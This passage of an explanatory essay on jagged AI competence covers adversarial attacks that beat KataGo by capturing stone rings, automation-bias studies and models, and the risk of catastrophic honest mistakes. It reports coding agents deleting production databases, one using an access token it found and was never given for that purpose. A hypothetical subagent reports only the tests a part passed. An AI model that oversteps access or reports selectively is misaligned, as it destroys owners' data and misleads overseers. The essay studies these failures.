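More search helped, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer. KataGo's confidence was also badly calibrated on these positions. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

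The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, so its wins are not evidence of general skill. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and won more than 90 percent of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online. The expert won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that lead would almost never lose to anyone.

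### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after more training against the repaired program, the adversary won 47 percent of games against a version with 4,096 visits per move, again by capturing a ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, tested after more than twice as much practice on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The third was a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the board differently from KataGo's, trained from scratch.

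| Defence | New attack | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | KataGo gives away two stones and cannot legally retake | 512 visits | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions | A larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, found by a separately trained adversary | 512 visits | 81% |
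| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The defences were partly effective. The separately trained adversary won only 4 percent of games when the defended program had 4,096 visits, making it much weaker than the original attack. Learning to beat any one attack also took relatively little computing. In the nine-round contest, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues think that practice against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect the program.

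But the repaired programs did not learn to handle rings in general. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on, then lost to rings of a slightly different shape. To a human player, the new rings are barely different from the old ones, and a novice who has heard about the trick can avoid all of them.

Since the transformer had the same weakness, the type of network is unlikely to be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never see the positions it misjudges. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found that self-play also left gaps in a program's skill at Chomp, a much simpler game. Players take turns biting pieces from a rectangular chocolate bar, and whoever has to eat the poisoned corner loses. On 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards, the program made the right move whenever it could force a win.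 It matched a perfect player's move only 60.9 percent of the time on a 9 by 10 board and 47.4 percent of the time on a 10 by 11 board. This is weaker evidence of jaggedness than the Go results, because people would probably find those boards harder too. A player can win on a square board by mirroring the opponent's moves, but no such simple rule works on the others.

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program is not superhuman if strong human players can beat it in this way. That is reasonable if "superhuman" means able to beat any person playing any strategy. In the more usual sense, KataGo is superhuman because it beats people who are simply trying to play good Go. An index based on average performance would give KataGo the highest possible score for Go and would not reveal this weakness.

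The same distinction applies to a recent Go match. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage worth about 17 points and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Shin won by 4.5 and 11.5 points, so KataGo seems to have made up some of the deficit even in the games it lost. He won by playing cautiously to protect his lead, and the match is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength under a time limit.

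A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a live broadcast that people can beat the best programs by playing chaotic, apparently stupid moves, even after giving them a nine-stone handicap (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). Ke gave no win rates, but his description closely matches what Wang's co-author had done. If Ke is right about current programs, more than three years of attempts have not removed the blind spot.

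### Whether jaggedness will last

Many people who expect rapid progress in AI also expect AI to become less jagged. Toner describes two versions of this view. In one, companies will soon have AI workers that can do everything a human remote worker can, so they won't have to rearrange jobs around what AI can't do. In the other, AI systems will take over AI research and use it to fix their remaining weaknesses. Morris and colleagues expect the frontier to stay jagged, although they accept that a sufficiently advanced system might eliminate its relative weaknesses by teaching itself.

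Toner also thinks the unevenness may continue, but does not conclude that progress will be slow. AI could eventually surpass people at nearly everything and still acquire its skills in an odd order, years apart. Toner compares this to hot and cold water mixing in a tank. The temperature will even out in the end, but until then any given spot may be hot or cold. The uneven period matters more than the end state for the risk of honest mistakes, because that is when people will be deciding which jobs to hand over to AI.

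Mitchell gives a deeper reason to expect gaps, which is that the inconsistency arguably comes from how language models learn. The essay in The Yale Review quotes Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, who said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the problem is fundamental. If so, more training would fill the gaps developers know about and leave others nearby, as happened with KataGo's rings. But this argument doesn't establish how large the remaining gaps will be, because a model that generalizes worse than a person may still have seen so much in training that it seldom needs to generalize.

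How jagged AI becomes depends largely on whether automated research can improve skills that are hard to check. An automated researcher can try thousands of ways to make a model better at mathematics and keep the ones that work. To make a model better at long-term strategy, it would first need a reliable way to tell good strategy from bad, which developers lack. Automated researchers might invent better tests, and organisations might start writing down more of what their staff know. But if neither happens, faster research could make AI more jagged for a while, because the skills that are easy to measure would improve first.

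The most recent evidence suggests that the gaps in AI competence have changed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes several ambitious projects that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took on in response to short requests. Mollick considers Fable "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He calls it "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. These gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

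One task was to recreate a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable built a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list and annotated the poems with Auden's own published remarks. Mollick checked it with help from other AI systems and found no major errors. But he had asked for something fun, and the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests. The next was a children's game with bells to ring. When Mollick asked for explanations of why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, Fable wrote confident readings that did not account for what Auden had said on those points. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but found none of them on its own.

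Mollick admits that it is sometimes hard to tell whether such a case shows a weakness in the AI, a vague request or a difference in taste. This is a problem for the jaggedness index, which needs a score for every task and a human average to compare it with. It is also a problem for users, who can easily see that 185 kiwis is the wrong answer but need to know Auden to notice what is missing from a fluent reading of a poem.

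Mollick also asked Fable to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. Fable screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and designed a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before launch because he worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them something good in return, so Fable's ability to run the business remains untested.

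One person chose these examples to show what a new model can do. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a commentary on the post, finds them convincing but could not afford to try the same things. Downes also quotes Mollick, who finds this phase of jagged AGI exciting but wonders, "a bit anxiously," how long it will last.

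## Why strength in one domain invites trust in another

Most people would trust a colleague who can solve differential equations to do long division. Someone who has seen an AI system do something impressive may trust it in the same way, but if its competence is jagged, it may be weakest at some of the tasks that look similar or easier.

An average score can mislead people in the same way. Suppose a system decides how urgently to respond to emergency calls. It is right on 99 percent of common calls and 60 percent of rare ones, such as unusual poisonings. Nine calls in ten are common, so its average accuracy is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 60 = 95.1 percent. A human dispatcher working alone is right 85 percent of the time on both kinds.

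| Who decides | Errors on 900 common calls | Errors on 100 rare calls | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | 135 | 15 | 85% |
| System | 9 | 40 | 95.1% |
| System on common calls, dispatcher on rare ones | 9 | 15 | 97.6% |

A dispatcher who follows the system on every call gains 14 points of accuracy on common calls and loses 25 on rare ones. If all errors are equally bad, this reduces the total harm. But if an error on a rare call does k times as much harm as one on a common call, the total harm is 135 + 15k for the dispatcher alone and 9 + 40k for the system, so the system does more harm once k exceeds about 5. If k is 50, the totals are 885 and 2,009, even though the system is still more accurate on average.

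Dividing the work gives the best result, but the dispatcher has to recognise a rare call before deciding whether to trust the system with it. Early experience may not help much, because about 37 percent of dispatchers who checked their first 20 calls would see no errors (0.951²⁰ ≈ 0.37).

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it and using one's own judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the concept to research on aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that the bias produces errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A dispatcher might send an ambulance too late because the system rated a call as minor, or fail to ask about poisons because the system raised no alarm.

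According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to a machine's mistakes after it has earned some trust. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. Every reader saw the ten good suggestions first, so the study can't show how much of the deference those suggestions caused.

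Dell'Acqua found a similar effect among recruiters. Those with high-quality AI became careless and less skilled in their own judgment, according to Mollick's *Centaurs and Cyborgs* on One Useful Thing.

### The consultant experiment

Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues named the "jagged frontier" in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7 percent of the firm's consultants at their level. Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to use it well.

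About half of the consultants, 385, developed a new shoe for a neglected market. Their 18 tasks included proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could produce useful work on these tasks.

The other 373 advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential. The researchers built this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong unless the user guided it. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but details in interviews with company insiders changed the answer.

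| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

GPT-4 made the consultants faster in both halves of the experiment, but also more likely to get the brand case wrong. They had good reason to try hard, since the best performers were mentioned to their supervisors and the worst lost credit towards their bonuses.

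The coherence scores suggest why such errors might survive review. The graders did not know the right answer and scored each recommendation only on how clear and persuasive it was. Even among consultants who gave the wrong answer, those who had used GPT-4 scored well over a point higher than those who hadn't. A manager who judges an analysis by how well it is argued would have been more confident in the worse work.

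The experiment is weaker evidence about how trust spreads from one task to another. No consultant did both halves, so nobody saw GPT-4 do well on the shoe task and then trusted it on the brand task. There was also only one brand case, and Mollick writes that the team found it difficult to design a task on which skilled people would consistently beat the AI. The result shows what can happen when the AI is wrong and convincing, but not how often that happens at work. Current models would probably solve this case, but that doesn't tell users which tasks AI still gets wrong.

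### Doctors and faulty advice

In more recent trials, researchers have deliberately inserted errors into AI advice. These trials measure how people respond to a given error, so the results depend less on the age of the model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered advice from GPT-4o, and the other half could consult advice with errors inserted in three of the six cases.

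Doctors offered sound AI advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Consulting the AI was optional, but about 70 percent of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without access to the AI, so some or all of the gap may come from sound advice raising scores rather than flawed advice lowering them.

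*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects by having each doctor answer every question before seeing the AI's answer. The 46 dermatology doctors used CORA, a system that cites medical sources for its answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 of their own errors but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

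The doctors also judged whether CORA's citations supported its answer. Their judgments were closely related to whether they changed their minds:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

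The doctors' reliance on citations was reasonable, since CORA answered 93 percent of questions correctly when most raters found a supportive citation and 66 percent when they did not. But the same habit led them to give up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong one seemed well supported. The sample is small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Doctors who already believed CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously.

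Pathologists in another experiment rarely followed the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 assessments in which they estimated a percentage from tissue images and then saw the AI's advice. They switched to the AI's side of a 25 percent threshold in only 67 assessments. In 38 of those, about 7 percent of the total, they replaced a right judgment with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these switches from right to wrong more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

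The 7 percent figure counts every assessment, including those where the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so it understates how often wrong advice misled experts. By the same measure, the dermatologists' rate was only 3 percent, even though they gave up most of their right answers when a wrong one seemed to have good support. The pathologists' changes also did more harm than good, by 38 to 29, while most of the dermatologists' changes were improvements.

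Some evidence from ordinary practice is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier told the two sets apart barely better than chance, so there was no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But a test like this could easily miss a few doctors who each adopted one bad suggestion.

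Not all of this deference is specific to machines. Gaube and colleagues gave people advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) notes that bad advice reduced accuracy regardless of the label. An AI adviser may still be more dangerous than a human one if people consult it more often or on more subjects.

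### What experience can teach

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans examines how far users can learn an AI system's weak points by working with it. He assumes rational users who would rely on the AI only where it helps but can't tell where that is.

Gans arranges all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at randomly scattered points, with λ points per unit of length on average. Between them the right answer wanders randomly, and the AI guesses by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. For a task at distance a from the known point on one side and b from the point on the other, the expected squared error is

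σ² = ab / (a + b)

The error, σ², is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of a wide gap. Relying on the AI for a task is worth 1 − σ²/q to the user, where q is the largest error the user can accept, and not relying on it is worth 0. When the stakes are high, q is small.

Users run into wide gaps more often than the average gap length suggests. Gans compares the known points to pylons under a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the walk on long spans, so they experience an average of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the points are randomly scattered, the gap around a task is on average twice as long as the average gap. The average error is then 1/(3λ), but a benchmark with one question per gap would measure it as 1/(6λ).

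Suppose λ is 1 and q is 1/4. The benchmark shows an average error of 1/6, which suggests that the AI is worth 1 − (1/6)/(1/4) = 1/3 per task. But a user who relies on it for every task faces an average error of 1/3, so the AI is actually worth 1 − (1/3)/(1/4) = −1/3 per task, and the user would do better without it. About 26 percent of tasks lie in gaps no longer than 1, where the error never exceeds 1/4, so a user who could see the gaps would still benefit from the AI.

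Adding knowledge reduces all the errors but leaves their pattern the same. With twice as many pylons, the spans are 1 and 4 metres long, and the walker still spends 80 percent of the time on the long ones. A developer does better to fill the widest gaps first, but on a benchmark with one question per gap, filling a wide gap raises the score no more than filling a narrow one.

The doubling depends on tasks arriving evenly along the line. Developers tend to have more data on the tasks people do most, so users may encounter wide gaps less often than Gans's model implies. In the emergency call example, the system handles most calls well, and the danger comes from the high stakes of the rest.

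Gans then lets users learn by checking the AI's answers and applying what they find to tasks they consider similar. Even if they always test the task they are least sure about, the guaranteed rate of learning is slow when tasks vary in many independent ways. Users can learn the AI's limits fairly quickly if they use it for one routine job with fixed templates, but not if they use it for everything.

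Users who avoid a type of task because the AI once failed at it may never learn that a newer version has improved. Gans focuses on this excessive caution and assumes that updates never make the AI worse at any task. But Waymo's August 2025 release made its cars worse at waiting for school buses. After an update like that, experience with the old version would give users false reassurance.

Learning also depends on knowing which tasks are similar for the AI. Gans allows users to be wrong about this but doesn't explore the consequences. If users assume that tasks similar for people are also similar for the AI, a success at one task will raise their trust in others where the AI is weak. Users also can learn only from errors they discover. A dispatcher who never hears what happened to a caller could use the system for years without finding out that it is bad at recognising poisonings.

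### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also trust an AI system too much because it agrees with them. Suppose a doctor suspects a disease after reading an article, and the AI suggests the same disease because its training data included that article. The doctor may take the AI's suggestion as independent evidence. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who answers a yes-or-no question with help from an AI. The worker and the AI each have cues, or small pieces of evidence, and all cues are equally informative. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the worker already has. A worker who neglects the overlap multiplies the AI's evidence by a trust weight, β, and adds the result to their own evidence. A β of 1 gives the AI's evidence full weight.

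Suppose the worker has 12 cues and is right 85 percent of the time alone. The AI has four cues, all of which the worker already has, so its advice adds nothing and the worker should ignore it. If the worker gives the advice full weight instead, those four cues count twice and the other eight once, and accuracy falls to 83.6 percent. If the AI had only one cue, also shared with the worker, accuracy would fall only to 84.2 percent, so the more capable AI does more harm. As the AI gains more cues, its advice becomes useful enough to make up for the double counting, unless the worker already has all of them.

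In this model, a worker who starts at 85 percent can lose at most 1.4 points by neglecting overlap at full weight. The consultants who used GPT-4 lost 14 to 25 points, so double counting alone can't explain their result. The researchers had chosen a case that GPT-4 would get wrong, and many consultants must have given its answer far more weight than their own reading of the interviews.

Lower trust gives some protection. Adding the AI's evidence can make the worker less accurate than working alone only if the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2. This threshold is one half when the worker gives the AI's evidence full weight (β = 1) and rises to seven eighths when the worker gives it a quarter of that (β = 1/4).

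Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 answers by online workers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone and then saw the response of GPT-4o or of Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. Their accuracy rose from 61 to 82 percent, but they gave the AI's evidence only about 29 percent of its proper weight. Workers who saw GPT-4o's responses scored 85.1 percent, below the 88.4 percent that GPT-4o would have scored alone. The estimated overlap was low, at 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama, but the data showed that workers did not ignore it completely.

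These workers mostly trusted the AI too little, the opposite of automation bias. But the finding is an average over many questions, and a person can trust a system too little on most tasks and too much on a few. The emergency dispatcher would make both mistakes by ignoring the system on some common calls and following it on the rare ones.

The workers also showed some good judgment. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's based on the worker's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. The rule beat the workers who had GPT-4o by 2.6 points, mainly by following the AI more often when the worker and the AI disagreed. But it did 1.4 points worse than the workers who had Llama, probably because those workers could read the AI's reasoning and reject it when it was poor.

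### Attempts to correct trust

General instruction in using AI has a mixed record. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still did worse when the advice was flawed, although the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. The consultants who received the overview did better on the shoe tasks but were right less often on the brand case, 60 percent of the time instead of 70.6. That difference could be due to chance, and the overview taught them to use AI effectively rather than to be suspicious of it. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from AI after such training.

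Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice has better support. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since the dermatologists and pathologists also decided first and still gave up right answers. It may not be essential either. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Neither order clearly outperformed the AI alone.

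Explanations can make over-reliance worse, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer is persuasive. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations help when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem. If an AI says that x = 7 solves an equation, a user can check by substituting 7. To check GPT-4's recommendation about the brands, a consultant had to read all the interviews, which was most of the work. Citations fall in between. They helped the dermatologists overall, but checking whether a source supports an answer is easier than checking whether the answer fits the patient.

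A display of the system's confidence could in principle help users much more, because it concerns the task at hand. Suppose the emergency call system shows low confidence on 80 of the 100 rare calls and 45 of the 900 common ones, and the dispatcher handles those calls alone. If the rare calls it doesn't flag are no harder than the ones it does, errors on rare calls drop from 40 to 20. If it flags only 20 of the rare calls, 35 errors remain, and the dispatcher may be less watchful on the other 80 because the system appeared confident. In Gans's model, a user who knows the exact error in advance always benefits from having the AI, but the advantage over blind reliance disappears as that information gets noisier. Models are often overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, so the display may be least reliable on those tasks, where users need it most.

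Morris and colleagues suggest publishing a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses relative to people, partly so that users know what to expect. They have not tested whether profiles change anyone's behaviour. They also note that a model's benchmark profile may differ from what users experience, perhaps because users don't know how to prompt the model or because the benchmarks don't resemble real work.

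A profile of the emergency call system would need separate scores for common and rare calls, since a single score of 95.1 percent for "call assessment" would hide the difference between them. More detailed profiles are harder to use, because people must work out which entry applies to their task. A low score for combining interviews with financial data might have warned the consultants, but only if they had noticed that the brand case depended on the interviews. Most of those working without AI noticed this. Those with GPT-4 spent 7 to 11 minutes less on the case, so they had less opportunity to notice it.

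## Could an honest mistake be catastrophic?

Misplaced trust in GPT-4 led consultants to recommend the wrong brand, and misplaced trust in an emergency call system could cost lives. Neither comes near what Shah and colleagues at DeepMind call severe harm, an incident that significantly harms humanity. To argue that an honest mistake could do that much damage, one needs four premises:

1. People give AI systems decisions with extreme stakes.
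2. In those jobs, the systems encounter situations they cannot handle.
3. Some of the resulting errors do severe damage instead of just leaving the job undone.
4. Nothing stops or reverses these errors in time.

All four have to be true of the same event, so the risk may be small even if each premise is sometimes true. Suppose AI systems make a million extreme-stakes decisions a year. One in 1,000 is beyond the system's ability, one in 1,000 of those leads to an error that could cause a catastrophe, and safety checks stop 99 percent of such errors. The expected number of catastrophes is

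1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.01 per year

or one a century. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The last fraction is especially easy to get wrong, because engineers usually measure how well a check catches ordinary errors. An event strange enough to confuse the AI may also confuse whoever is checking it. If the check stops only 90 percent of errors in such cases, the rate rises to one catastrophe a decade.

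### Deaths on record

Nothing like this has happened yet. For *Death by AI*, a survey published in April 2026, Tuovinen searched three public databases of AI incidents for cases in which someone died or nearly died. More than 50 involved robots, a category that includes vehicles. Well over 30 of these were fatal accidents involving self-driving or partly self-driving cars, mostly Teslas, and about 15 involved robotic weapons or other military uses. The remaining cases included drivers who died following navigation apps and people who harmed themselves after talking to chatbots.

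These counts overstate the part AI played. In many of the Tesla crashes, it is unclear whether the car was driving itself. In nearly all the military cases, a person decided to attack, and some of the robots had no AI. Not all the deaths were due to honest mistakes either, since a recommendation algorithm that promotes dangerous videos may be doing what its developers rewarded.

The databases probably also miss a lot. They rely on public reports, so they are much better at recording a car crash than harm that is spread thinly over many people. Tuovinen lists an algorithm that ranked patients for liver transplants and another that set staffing in a care home. If such a system raised the death rate by 2 percent, there might be no single event to report, and only a statistical comparison would reveal the harm.

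A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If the true rate were one catastrophe a century, any given decade would have a 90 percent chance of passing without one. And the record covers only the powers people have given AI so far.

### How much people will let AI decide

Shah and colleagues argue that there are few settings where a small number of actions could plausibly cause severe harm without an adversary, and that governments could simply ban AI from those settings. The leaders of the United States and China have already affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

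They find severe harm from mistakes most plausible in scientific research and military use. Their example from research is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Scientists warned in 2024 that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Without that warning, an AI system might have developed mirror life unaware of the danger.

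A ban would not help much here, because the stakes of a research project are unknown until someone understands what the result could do. A project to make longer-lasting drugs from mirror-image molecules would look like ordinary laboratory work. But turning such work into a living organism would take people years, which would give other scientists a chance to notice the danger.

The stakes are obvious in military use. Shah and colleagues worry that competition could lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks. A commander who thinks the enemy's system reacts in seconds has a reason to remove the human who slows down their own.

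Companies face competition too, but some researchers expect it to make them more careful. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that developers and users have the main responsibility for preventing AI accidents, as with other technologies. It says that market forces often give them enough reason to do so, and that regulation should fill the gaps. Its example is the self-driving car industry, where Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the leader, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence.

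Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best when an accident ruins the company responsible but not everyone else. They acknowledge that some companies may be too powerful for that. If one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, they write, its misbehaviour could cause catastrophic data loss, and the company's later failure would be little comfort. They regard such concentrated power as a bigger problem than the accident itself. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their optimism does not extend to the setting where Shah and colleagues worry most about competition.

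Another reason for doubt is Morris and colleagues' point that uneven systems will still need people, but this protects only against weaknesses people know about. If an electricity company knows that its AI is bad at scheduling repairs, it will keep engineers for that job. It has no reason to keep anyone on hand for a weakness like KataGo's failure to recognize rings of stones, which went unnoticed until another program searched for it.

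The premise about stakes is therefore mostly a forecast. It depends on what governments and companies hand over to AI systems, and they could still choose not to.

### Better systems in harder jobs

The premise that AI will meet situations it cannot handle has much better support. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and still drove past stopped school buses, and leading coding agents predicted success on most of the tasks they failed.

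A more capable AI system would make fewer errors in the same job. Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information, and conclude that making AI systems more capable is a major part of the solution. But people will also give more capable systems more work and harder work. If the error rate falls tenfold while the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, there will be ten times as many errors.

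Making an AI system more capable doesn't give it missing information either. Shah and colleagues note that doctors and nurses often pass on important facts by word of mouth. An AI system that sees only the digital records might choose the wrong treatment, however well it reasons.

Information can also go missing inside a large AI system. Suppose a project agent divides a job among several other agents, and one of them finds that a part becomes unreliable in the cold. It reports only that the part passed its tests at normal temperatures, so the project agent approves the part for use in winter. Shah and colleagues compare this kind of failure to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when upper management did not take engineers' concerns seriously enough.

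### Damage by incompetent systems

Many people would agree that AI will keep making mistakes but expect most of them to be harmless. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas a capability failure risks only accidents due to incompetence.

We have good reason to expect wrong goals to be more dangerous than honest mistakes, but rare accidents add up. Suppose an agent can take 10,000 different actions, one of which would be disastrous. An agent whose goal is served by the disaster will choose that action at the first opportunity, while one that errs by acting at random will choose it about once in 10,000 errors. After 10,000 random errors, the chance that at least one has been disastrous is 63 percent.

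In 2018, Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, made a similar case about AI that is trying to do what people want. Shah thought such a system could make mistakes but was much less likely to cause human extinction, though it still could, for example by building an unaligned successor. Shah thought incompetence would probably lead to small problems, and expected a well-motivated system to easily realise that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it understood people's values better.

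Christiano argues that high stakes can make even a benign failure existential. The size of an accident depends on what the system controls as well as how clever it is. Some very large disasters were "accidents due to incompetence", including the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, where operators disabled safety systems on a reactor whose dangers they did not fully understand.

A system can also be highly competent but rely on one false assumption, so that it carries out the wrong action skilfully, as MCAS did. Several coding agents have destroyed data in this way.

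In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. The agent used Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud servers according to a record of what exists. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424*, someone restored an outdated copy of that record, and Terraform then received a command to destroy everything listed in it. The command wiped out two and a half years of students' work on an online course platform, along with the automatic backups, as Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on alexeyondata. Amazon, which hosted the platform, helped restore the data in about 24 hours.

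In April, an agent made by the software company Cursor and running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms rely on. The founder reported that the agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file (Ticong, 2026, *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*). Nobody had told it to delete the database. Railway, the company that stored the data, says the agent decided that deleting it was a reasonable step towards fixing something else (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

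The PocketOS case is not a pure example of an honest mistake, because the agent used a credential that nobody had given it for that purpose. A careful assistant would have asked first. But there is no sign that the agent was aiming to destroy the data, and it was wrong about what the deletion would achieve.

The case also shows that Shah's expectation that a well-motivated system would avoid irreversible actions holds only if the system knows which actions are irreversible. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its command by another route, where deletions took effect immediately.

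The researcher Wei Dai replied to Shah that reversibility depends on what one values. Cutting down an old forest and replanting it is reversible to someone who cares only about timber. Dai also worried that well-meaning AI could damage people's values themselves, for example by giving people new powers faster than their moral understanding could develop, or by sincerely making persuasive arguments that are wrong. Most such harm would build up slowly, so DeepMind's scheme would treat it as a structural risk. But it would be severe, and it could happen without any AI system having bad intentions.

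### How permanent the losses were

PocketOS suffered a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway also extended its 48-hour delay to the route the agent had used.

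In July, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Another agent reportedly erased the finished season of a television show weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

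*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and we can't calculate an error rate from the count because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely. Still, the count supports the claim that these accidents are more than a few anecdotes.

So there is good evidence that honest mistakes can do real damage on a small scale. In each of the individual cases, one agent harmed one project or company. To cause severe harm, an error would have to affect something far more important or happen in many places at once.

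### A thousand systems failing together

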